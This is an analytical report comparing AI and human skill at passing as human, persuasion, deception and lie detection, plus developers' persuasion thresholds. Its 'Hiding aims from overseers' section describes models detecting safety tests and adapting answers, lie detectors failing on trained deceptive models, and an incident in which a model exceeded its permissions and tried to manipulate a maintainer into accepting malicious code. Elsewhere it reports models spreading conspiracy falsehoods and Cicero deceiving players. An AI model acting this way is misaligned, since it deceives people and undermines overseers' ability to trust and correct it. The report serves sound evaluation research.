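In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, then says which is the person. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average judge would have at most a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction rather than a threshold for passing the test.

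In June 2014, Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, convinced 10 of 30 judges in a contest at the Royal Society in London that it was human. The University of Reading, which ran the contest, treated the 30 per cent error rate in Turing's prediction as a pass mark. Because the chatbot had fooled 33 per cent of the judges, the university announced that a computer had passed the Turing test, and headlines called it a "world first".

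Goostman's result fell short of near parity. A judge who must pick one of two partners as the human, and can't tell them apart, will pick the machine half the time. Goostman got about a third of the picks, so it lost to the real person by two to one, which puts it about 120 Elo points behind. With only 30 judges, its true rate could have been anywhere from about 17 to 53 per cent, so the contest didn't establish that Turing's prediction had come true. The chatbot's character also helped it, since judges could put strange answers down to the character's age and English.

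A score of 50 per cent means parity only if the judge has to choose between two partners. In a simpler version of the test, the judge talks to one partner and says whether it is a person or a machine. Judges who expect a trick often take real people for machines, so parity in that version is whatever score real people get. *Who are you?* cites a test of this kind in which judges took GPT-4 for a human 49.7 per cent of the time and real people for human 66 per cent of the time, so GPT-4 was clearly behind.

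In 2025 experiments described in PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, returned to the version with two hidden partners. Each judge held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine. The researchers instructed some of the models to play a rather shy young person who used internet slang.

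| System | Share of judges who picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta), playing a character | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a character | 21% |

Judges took Llama for the human 56 per cent of the time, which was too close to 50 to distinguish from a tie. They took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 173 Elo points over the real people. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes this as the first time that judges in Turing's own set-up had taken models for human as often as they did actual humans.

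A page of instructions giving GPT-4.5 a character to play raised its rating by more than 270 Elo points. Without a character, it was about 100 points behind real people. Someone who had tested it only this way would have reported a clear human win and missed an ability the model already had.

If judges can't tell a model from a person, they'll be right half the time and the model will score 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 scored 73 per cent, so its judges were right only 27 per cent of the time, and a judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73 per cent of the time. The conversations evidently did differ, but the judges had the wrong idea of which one sounded human. People could correct that mistake once they learned about it, as Go players learned to beat KataGo, so a score far above 50 may be less durable than one close to it, and a model that scores 50 because nothing gives it away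 would be harder to catch.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated the test in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The model met the standard the researchers had set in advance, but the sample was small. Their measure, right verdicts minus wrong ones divided by the number of games, came to 0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.33. Even judges who would be right twice as often as wrong over many games could have produced this result by chance.

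AI can pass as human to ordinary judges in typed conversation, but by early 2026 it could not do so reliably in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who listened to spoken dialogues correctly judged whether a response came from a person or a machine 73 per cent of the time. This matters for fraud because a caller posing as a relative has to sound right as well as choose the right words.

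### Getting people to believe falsehoods

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) is the most direct test of whether AI is better than people at convincing others of falsehoods besides the claim to be human. Participants took an online quiz for money while a persuader chatted with them and steered them towards an answer, sometimes a wrong one. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, or another participant who could earn a bonus.

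When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7 per cent of the time with AI and 35.4 per cent with a person. When the persuader argued for the right answer, the figures were 88.6 and 85.1 per cent. Much of the difference between AI's 10.3-point lead for wrong answers and its 3.5-point lead for right ones is a ceiling effect, because quiz takers would have got many of the answers right anyway. Converted to odds, the lead is about 75 Elo points for wrong answers and 53 for right ones. AI was more persuasive than people in both cases, and there is only slight evidence that its advantage was greater when it argued for wrong answers.

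This is good evidence that AI has overtaken ordinary people at this task. But the human persuaders were not con artists or even salespeople. AI's lead also shrank during the quiz while the humans' effect held steady, so the result does not show that AI's advantage would last. Perhaps quiz takers grew tired of long, confident messages or began to distrust them.

Conspiracy theories are a tougher test, because most people have already heard that they are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each participant then had a text conversation with an AI that argued for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. A fact-checking program classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

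| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

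GPT-4o was about as good at promoting the theories as at refuting them. Removing its safeguards made little difference, since the standard version followed the instructions to mislead just as readily. In the first experiment, however, arguing for the truth produced large shifts more often. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16 per cent moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

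The newer models raised belief by more than GPT-4o had, which might mean that AI is getting better at this kind of deception. The rise is only suggestive, though, because Costello and colleagues recruited separate groups for each experiment, and participants in the last one also wrote social media posts.

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its effect by about two-thirds, partly because in about 15 per cent of conversations it then made no real attempt to argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 per cent of the standard model's. It could still mislead people by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which researchers call *paltering*. Checking each claim separately may not reveal this.

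A fourth recent model, GPT-5.2, behaved differently. When Costello and colleagues told it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of conversations and refused in another 15.6 per cent, and belief fell by 14 points on average. This result reflects the model's unwillingness to promote the theory and is not evidence that it lacks the ability to mislead. A model that can talk people out of a theory this effectively can presumably also talk them into one, if someone finds a way to make it comply.

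Two findings limit the harm. In the first experiment, participants were told right after the conversation that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level, but few people deceived outside a laboratory get such a prompt and thorough correction. People were also more careful in public than in private. The share willing to post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by at most nine points with any model after they heard the case for it.

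Costello and colleagues had no human persuaders, so their results can't show a crossover. Claude's 23 points aren't comparable with the 9.7 points that coached debaters achieved on political questions, because participants in the Costello study had picked a topic on which they were undecided. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 233 people on decisions about purchases and personal conflicts and found them susceptible too, but it also had no human manipulator for comparison.

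Phishing trials, which test fraudulent emails, compare AI with human experts. In a 2024 trial by Fred Heiding and colleagues, emails from AI and from experts each got 54 per cent of recipients to click on a link, against 12 per cent for ordinary spam. The trial divided only 101 recipients among four groups, so the margin of error on the difference between AI and the experts is nearly 30 percentage points. In an IBM trial the year before, AI's emails had a success rate of 11 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the experts' emails. These results are consistent with near-parity, but they are too imprecise to show which side was ahead.

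### Games of betrayal

Negotiation games seem to offer a cleaner contest, since they have a winner. In Diplomacy, seven players bargain in private, write down their moves in secret and may break any promise. Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people in 2022. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the points, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game.

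Meta's researchers designed Cicero to be largely honest, but Park and colleagues found games in which it deceived people, which they describe in their survey of AI deception. In one, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone moved there, and told Germany that England was off guard.

But Cicero's score doesn't show that it was a good liar. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen more games with people and assessed the program's tactics separately from its conversation. They concluded that it usually outplayed humans on the board but struggled with deception and persuasion. Poker programs bluff by calculating how often to bet on weak cards, which has little to do with inventing a believable story.

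A program can also lose a game of betrayal without being a bad liar. So Long Sucker's *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, an unsigned website, describes tests of a game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950, in which players have to betray their allies to win. Google's Gemini won 70 per cent of the complex games against other AI models, partly by inventing institutions to manipulate them. But the 605 people who played against AI won 88.4 per cent of the time. The site attributes the AI's losses to deception that failed on humans. Poor tactics could explain them just as well, and an anonymous report of one game is weak evidence.

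Still, that reversal is a reason to distrust tests in which only machines judge the lying. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compares people and AI at Mafia, a party game in which a secret minority tries to avoid discovery. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, reads the transcripts and guesses which two players were in the minority, and the study treats fewer correct guesses as a sign of better deception. GPT-4 Turbo's guesses might be worse for AI players because they lie better or because the model is better at interpreting human conversation, and only human judges could settle which explanation is right.

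Judging by these studies, AI is probably now better than ordinary people at persuading someone of a falsehood in a short text conversation. Nobody has yet run a contest against skilled deceivers like the one against champion debaters. The best human liars may not be far ahead of the average, since the human range in ordinary persuasion turned out to be narrow. But people who lie for a living may depend on skills that a typed quiz doesn't test, such as winning someone's trust over weeks.

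### Catching liars

People are bad at detecting lies. A 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo put their average accuracy at about 54 per cent, when guessing would give 50. Police officers and other professionals do hardly any better. A program therefore needs only a small advantage to outperform almost everyone, and programs seem to have had one for some time. According to *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), the accuracy reported for automated detectors that work from the words of a statement is now reliably higher than that of human judges.

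*Lie detection and language models* (Philosophy bear, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, reports that a language model given enough information could tell how speakers really felt about someone with up to 94 per cent accuracy. The test used a public collection of statements by 80 people, who had each described someone they liked and someone they disliked, once honestly and once pretending to feel the opposite. This is one blogger's best result on one collection, and people in the older studies, who scored 54 per cent, typically had less to go on, so the gap between the two scores overstates AI's lead.

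A lie detector can be far more accurate than any human and still not be accurate enough to act on alone where most people are honest. Suppose an insurer screens 1,000 claims, of which 20 are lies, with a detector that is right 94 per cent of the time about liars and honest people alike. It will catch about 19 of the liars and wrongly flag about 59 honest customers, so about three in four of the people it flags will be telling the truth.

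Detectors also face people who want to fool them. In the same study of adversarial attacks, people and a language model rewrote statements to mislead a trained detector. The model was better than the people at making deceptive statements pass as truthful, and it needed fewer attempts. As with the Go programs, high average accuracy didn't guarantee good results against a deliberate opponent. Advances in AI lying can cancel advances in AI lie detection, and fraud could rise or fall overall.

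In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) called AI "superhuman" at extracting secrets from people. The evidence came from conversation games with 16,000 participants, who had an incentive to withhold information if they were talking to an AI. An AI could therefore succeed partly by passing as human, which AI was already good at. Gausen gave no scores, so the talk doesn't show how large AI's lead was.

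The institute has also compared people with 35 AI models in a game where a "detective" has to infer a fact from someone who may be lying. AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), which reviews two years of experiments with more than 80,000 participants, lists models' powers of inference among the things the experiments have demonstrated. Giving all 35 models the same task puts them on a common scale, which the hacking contests lacked. But the game is easier for a detective than most real situations, because it has a definite hidden fact, while in most of life nobody confirms afterwards who was lying.

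At the start of 2026, AI models were worse than people at telling human speakers from machines, a skill needed to screen telephone calls for machine voices. *Human or Machine?* tested nine AI models on its spoken dialogues. The best model identified the speaker correctly 63 per cent of the time, ten percentage points below the human judges, and the average was 45 per cent. Several models labelled almost every speaker human.

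### Hiding aims from overseers

The remaining ability, deceiving overseers, underlies the gravest scenarios in AI safety. A model that pursued a goal its developers had not intended might hide this from the people and programs that check its work. If it could do so reliably, developers could put little trust in any of their other tests.

Tests of whether a model can hide misconduct from a monitor while doing assigned work rarely include people for comparison. Testers could hire people to attempt the same misconduct, but some monitors read a model's written reasoning, and there is nothing equivalent to read for a person. Without a human baseline, there is no way to tell when models match or overtake people.

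A human baseline might not help much anyway. An overseer needs to know whether the monitor can catch this model, and a model that hides its aims less well than a skilled spy could still get past a weak monitor.

Even the model's side of the score is hard to measure. A tester can't call a statement a lie without knowing what the model takes to be true. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that many models trained to lie for tests of lie detectors did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. They built 13 better test models and tried four detectors. On 31 other models that were only instructed to lie, all four detectors worked better the more capable the model was. On the 13 trained models, three of the four were much less accurate. The fourth, which reads the model's written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies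 and on honest answers, where guessing gives 0.5). Cooney and colleagues say this is partly an artefact, because they had used the written reasoning to confirm the models' hidden beliefs. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

OpenAI says that its newer models can also frequently tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that can tell may give the answers that testers expect. The UK's AI Security Institute found that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more generally that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are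 weakening.

That 96 per cent is less informative without the corresponding figure for real work. If the model also raises the possibility of a test in 90 per cent of ordinary tasks, its suspicion is almost unrelated to whether it is being tested, and it has little basis for behaving differently in tests. If it does so in only 5 per cent of ordinary tasks, the suspicion is about 19 times as common in tests, and good behaviour in tests would be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

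The earlier contests all assumed that the machine was performing as well as it could. That was a safe assumption for Deep Blue and Project Debater, which could not deliberately underperform, so more contests would have given a better measure of their strength. But if a model behaves differently whenever a situation looks like a test, repeating the test only measures its test behaviour more precisely.

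Incidents can provide evidence that tests can't, because nobody staged them. The UK institute describes one from the summer of 2026, in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what it had permission to do. Among other things, it tried to manipulate the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. A single incident doesn't show how often models behave this way, and any record of such incidents would omit cases in which a model successfully hid its aims.

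## Persuasion outside the laboratory

AI out-persuaded champion debaters and professional fundraisers in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but elections and propaganda campaigns have so far shown no comparable effect. One reason is that a persuader outside a laboratory first has to find somebody willing to listen. The gap may also depend on where people encounter AI. It did very well in a covert test on a forum where people ask others to argue with them, but had almost no effect in another covert test, where it slipped its arguments into everyday conversations.

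### A covert experiment on Reddit

People on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster whose view changes, even partly, awards a "delta" to the comment responsible. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had language models, including GPT-4o, comment there through accounts that posed as ordinary users. Some comments were based only on the post. For others, the researchers first used a second model to guess things like the poster's age and politics from their earlier posts. A third set came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

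The researchers' draft summary gave success rates of about 17, 18 and 9 per cent for these three methods, compared with about 3 per cent for ordinary users' comments. Linch reports that this put AI at the 98th percentile of real users. Guessing who the poster was added only about one percentage point, similar to the small gain from personal information in the larger laboratory experiments.

These rates are a poor measure of AI's lead over people, because nobody assigned posters at random to hear from a bot or a person. Many users comment casually, and a late comment may go unread, while the bots wrote a full argument every time. Ordinary users aren't skilled persuaders, so even beating them in a fair comparison would not show that AI could beat a professional. The posters had also asked to hear the other side, which few voters do.

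The researchers never asked the posters for consent. Their bots also posted under false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Reddit threatened legal action, and the university said that the researchers would not publish their findings, so outsiders can't check them.

Linch thinks the lying made the test more realistic, since people who use AI for illegitimate ends will lie too. In OpenAI's own test, contractors rated arguments like those on the forum and put GPT-4o at only about the 78th percentile. Ethical experiments may therefore understate what a model can do. But the difference between the two percentiles is weak evidence of that, because the contractors rated arguments, while the forum test measured whether posters changed their minds.

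### The steps an experiment removes

To win votes with a chatbot, a campaign has to complete several steps, most of which an experiment skips or makes easy.

| Step | In a typical experiment | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching people | Researchers recruit and pay them | Most people ignore the message |
| Holding attention | Participants agree to have a conversation | People can leave whenever they like |
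| Trust | Listeners have little reason to suspect a motive | The sender wants something, and may hide it |
| Duration | Researchers usually measure the effect within minutes | The effect has to last until the person acts |
| Competing messages | Nobody argues the other side | Opponents, friends and the news all do |

Researchers can restore some of these steps in their experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues measured duration with a follow-up survey, and Costello and colleagues introduced competing messages by correcting the AI's false claims. Reach and attention are harder to reproduce with paid volunteers.

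### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under more ordinary conditions. They built a chatbot resembling ChatGPT or Claude and recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly changed some participants' chatbots to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation over the next eight weeks. Another group kept the unmodified chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

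The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The researchers had expected nearly everyone with a modified chatbot to encounter its arguments. After five weeks only a third had, so they added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end. The chatbot still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations.

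Poor reach explains roughly a factor of two of the tenfold gap. Assigning people to a modified chatbot raised the share who heard its argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who heard it was about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. This is a fifth of the open conversation's effect, and the remaining factor of five comes from something about the message or its timing.

The covert message was much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Participants had also often heard it weeks before the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. If that effect faded to 40 per cent of its initial size within a month, as GPT-4o's roughly did in an earlier experiment, it would be about 0.14, twice the covert effect on people who heard the argument. Repeating the covert message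 doesn't seem to make it more persuasive. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for the message heard it 2.4 times as often as the third with the fewest, and were no more persuaded.

Some participants noticed the bias. The modified chatbot's users were more likely than other participants to say it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that made its chatbot argue harder might therefore lose customers.

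A determined company could do better than this experiment suggests, because Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training, and told it to be discreet. But they paid people to use it at least ten times a week and chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, so covert persuasion in a heated election might have even less effect. The experiment also had no human persuaders. A friend who occasionally made a 54-word remark in conversation might have had just as little effect, so the result doesn't show that AI loses its lead over people outside the laboratory.

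### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used AI chatbots to text voters directly. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who is "personally pretty against AI", used them as another way to make voters feel heard.

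Few voters replied. In one campaign Tadepalli cites, 1.7 per cent of targeted voters responded, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. In an April election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, a group supporting the liberal candidate texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters and received over 10,000 replies, or about 0.9 per cent, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). A partner at Vector Political, which sells AI texting, gave a rate of 5 to 10 per cent in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*. But the firm's 2.5 million texts had led to only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred. People may get several texts each, which would explain some of the difference.

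The poor response may not be specific to politics by text message. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a *Science* news feature, mentions that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk to an AI about politics.

A rough calculation shows why the reply rate matters so much. If a campaign texts 100,000 voters, 1.7 per cent reply, and 15 per cent of those who reply have a long conversation, the chatbot talks at length with 255 people. If it wins over 21 per cent of them, as the open conversation about basic income did, the campaign gains about 54 votes, and fewer if the effect fades before polling day. Coached champion debaters, who were about 70 per cent as persuasive as AI, would gain about 37. Using AI instead of the champions would therefore add about 16 votes, while doubling the reply rate would add another 54.

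AI's larger advantage is in scale. A chatbot could hold more hour-long conversations in one evening than a human debater could in six working weeks.

### What the election results can show

Tadepalli also argues from the election results. Republicans bought most of the AI-generated advertising and lost badly. If the advertising had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

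Many other things could explain the result. The president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, and polls can miss for reasons unrelated to advertising, such as who agrees to answer them. The polls would already have reflected any voters whom AI won over early.

The advertising was also too small a part of the campaign to decide it. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and that Republican-affiliated groups placed 90 per cent of the ads. But total advertising spending had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI-generated ads made up less than 3 per cent of it. The ads do not test the conversational skill that AI showed in the experiments either.

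The poll miss does rule out a very large effect. Suppose polling errors in such races favour neither party and have a standard deviation of three points. Republicans doing four points worse than the polls predicted is then about 37 times as likely if the ads had no effect as if they gave Republicans a late swing of five points. But it is only about 1.3 times as likely if the ads had no effect as if they gave Republicans half a point, which could still decide a close race. Inferring persuasion from election results can also give the opposite answer. In Wisconsin the chatbot's candidate won easily, but 10,000 replies can't explain such a lopsided win.

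Tadepalli's better evidence is that the campaigns themselves admitted the AI ads weren't very effective. But most campaigning by people also has little effect, so AI could be better than every human canvasser and still barely affect an election. Joshua Kalla, one of the researchers behind the covert chatbot, and David Broockman had earlier found minimal persuasive effects in a review of 49 field experiments on campaign contact in general elections. Velez and colleagues also say their covert arguments had an effect comparable to that of campaign advertisements on a candidate's popularity.

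### Influence operations

Governments that run covert propaganda have fewer scruples than political campaigns and more reason to exploit persuasive AI. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on how covert propaganda groups use ChatGPT. Tadepalli recounts that the first report covered five operations, none of which scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation's material spreads. Because nobody else was replying to their posts, many operations had ChatGPT write replies.

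These operations failed to reach many real readers, so their record is little evidence of how persuasive the text would have been to someone who read it. The first report also describes the models and methods of 2024, so it can't represent every operation since. OpenAI can report only the operations it detects on its own service, which excludes groups that run an open-weight model on their own computers, although someone would probably notice an operation that won a large audience.

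Tadepalli also describes hundreds of fake Twitter accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind. That is plausible, but people rarely say when an anonymous post has persuaded them, so seeing no effect is weak evidence that there was none.

### Ability and reach

Tadepalli concludes that superhuman persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. Simon thinks the main obstacle is getting people's attention, and that changing a view someone already holds is harder still. These limits apply to bad uses and also to good ones, such as a chatbot that helps people give up smoking.

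Linch, in Forethought's assessment of October 2026, goes further and rates AI's persuasive ability somewhere between the median person and the median professional. This rating is compatible with a win over world champions because Linch's definition of persuasion also includes building relationships, capturing attention and inventing new ideologies. A program can be the best in the world at a 14-minute argument and still be mediocre at those. Linch also gives more weight to the general impression of AI's real-world effects than to the experiments, and admits moderate uncertainty.

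That weighting makes sense for the broad definition, since a persuader who can't get attention lacks part of the skill. It is less useful for judging what AI can do once someone is listening, because low impact might come from things that have little to do with the model's ability, such as few people using AI this way or voters ignoring texts of every kind.

The experimenters accept that reach is uncertain, but Hackenburg and colleagues still see "significant implications for political communication". There is good reason to take text conversations seriously, because campaigns already pay for them and people increasingly start them. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate, commissioned by a Democratic-aligned firm, that chatbots get 650,000 questions about politics every week. Campaigns have to compete for people's attention, but someone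 who asks a chatbot about a candidate is already giving it.

Conversations about elections are still a small share of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01 per cent included a request for advice on how to vote.

AI's cost advantage is also far smaller than the near-zero cost of running a chatbot might suggest. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuades a voter for $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. A million dollars would therefore win over about 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000, which could matter in a close race. But if every campaign sends more texts because they are cheap, voters may answer fewer of them. Jessica Alter, who chairs a group that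 helps Democrats with digital campaigning, told NPR that political texts worked until campaigns overused them.

### Signs that the gap is closing

Election results will probably not reveal a modest effect. If texting wins 54 votes per 100,000 voters, an experiment would need more than 13 million voters in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. A campaign could learn much more by waiting until voters reply and are willing to talk, then randomly assigning them to a chatbot or a skilled person. If the chatbot won over 21 per cent and the person 15, about 1,000 voters in each group would be enough to detect the difference right after the conversation. If only 40 per cent of each effect lasted until polling day, the campaign would need about 6,000.

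A lead in that test would show that AI's superiority holds with real voters, but the number of voters who reply would still limit its impact. It would be more worrying if reply rates rose well above 1 or 2 per cent and stayed there as the novelty wore off, if the cost per persuaded voter fell sharply, or if campaigns kept buying AI conversations after testing them against their other methods.

To track covert persuasion, researchers could repeat the eight-week experiment with newer models. In 2026, the covert effect was about a tenth of the open one. If it rose to a third or a half without users noticing, a company could influence opinion far more than it can now. Velez and colleagues also recommend measuring how often people encounter persuasive content in ordinary use, and suggest that outsiders regularly send chatbots the same questions to see whether the answers become more political.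 These audits could detect an attempt at persuasion before it reached many people, though they wouldn't show whether anyone had changed their mind.

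## How developers and regulators use comparisons with people

No one can measure a model's effect on voters before its release, so developers rely largely on tests when deciding whether to release it. In 2023 OpenAI planned to restrict models based partly on how they compared with human persuaders. By late 2026 neither OpenAI nor Google had a rule that took effect when a model matched people at persuasion, although both still used human comparisons for other dangers.

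### OpenAI's persuasion levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models on four dangers. One was persuasion, which included deception.

| Level | A model is as persuasive as | Could OpenAI release it? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Yes |
| Medium | A typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Yes |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Only if safeguards lowered the rating |
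| Critical | Nobody: it could get almost anyone to act against their own interest | No, and development had to stop unless safeguards lowered the rating |

OpenAI rated the ability to persuade as well as ordinary people do as Medium, a level at which a model could still be sold. It chose Medium over Low because strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, but a model can produce persuasive content up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. OpenAI compared this to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce".

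OpenAI's Medium and High thresholds for persuasion were far apart. Professional canvassers and champion debaters are more persuasive than a random person, but they don't change whole countries. People who do usually have fame or public office as well as skill, and testers can't recruit them for a short experiment. OpenAI acknowledged that its thresholds were speculative.

One of its tests compared GPT-4o's arguments with those of users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and contractors put GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile. Linch notes that this is relative to people who had chosen to comment. A tie with the typical user would be the 50th percentile, so GPT-4o had passed the Medium standard, at least for written arguments. But no percentile on this test could have shown that a model met the High standard, because even the forum's best users are not national leaders.

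In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers tracked under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), judging that it did not fit the criteria. The framework tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A stolen election probably wouldn't count as severe unless it led to something like a war. Persuasion could more easily meet the requirement that the harm be new, since OpenAI counts an old harm as new if AI makes it possible at a much larger scale or lower cost.

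OpenAI now relies on banning political campaigning with its products and on investigating misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. OpenAI also removed the Low and Medium levels for every danger, because it had not used them in its decisions.

The removal came about a month after OpenAI released the version of GPT-4o that had probably overtaken champion debaters. Nobody had yet published evidence of that, so it can't have been an obvious reason to keep the category.

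### The rules in late 2026

By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The current wording is in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, so that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI.

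That definition does not compare the model with human persuaders. A model more persuasive than every professional could stay below the threshold because few people listen to it, while one less persuasive than most professionals could cross it by talking to millions. Defining the danger by expected harm is sensible, but expected harm is much harder to measure than how far a model outperforms canvassers. Google describes the threshold as exploratory.

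Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a persuasion test with 610 participants. Some talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use, while the others read flashcards with common arguments. Google measured changes in opinion and whether people would donate to a cause or sign a petition. On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro had significantly more effect than the flashcards. It used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective. Google concluded that the model was not near the "alert threshold", a level set low enough to give early warning.

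The test had no human persuaders, so it could not have detected parity with people. It could also have missed a real improvement between the two models. Even if 421 people talked to each model, and their final opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.4 points.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has fifteen pages on manipulation and includes testing by outside groups. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyber attacks and on chemical and biological weapons but none on manipulation, which suggests that manipulation had not triggered similar safeguards.

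The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. The code leaves each company to define its own levels of risk and sets no standard based on human performance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet this code and a Californian law, has tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI considers its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

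Human comparisons do have consequences elsewhere in the same documents:

| Rule | Humans it refers to | What reaching their level triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, persuasion, 2023–25 | A typical person | A Medium rating, which still allowed release |
| OpenAI, manipulation, 2026 | None | Nothing |
| Google, manipulation, 2026 | None | Nothing |
| EU code, manipulation | None | Nothing specific |
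| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | A mid-career research engineer, as an assistant to every OpenAI researcher | Strict security controls |
| OpenAI, loss of control | An expert doing complex, sustained work | The second of three risk tiers, if the model can also reliably evade detection |
| Google, automation of AI research | Any team at Google working to improve AI | The highest security level that Google recommends |

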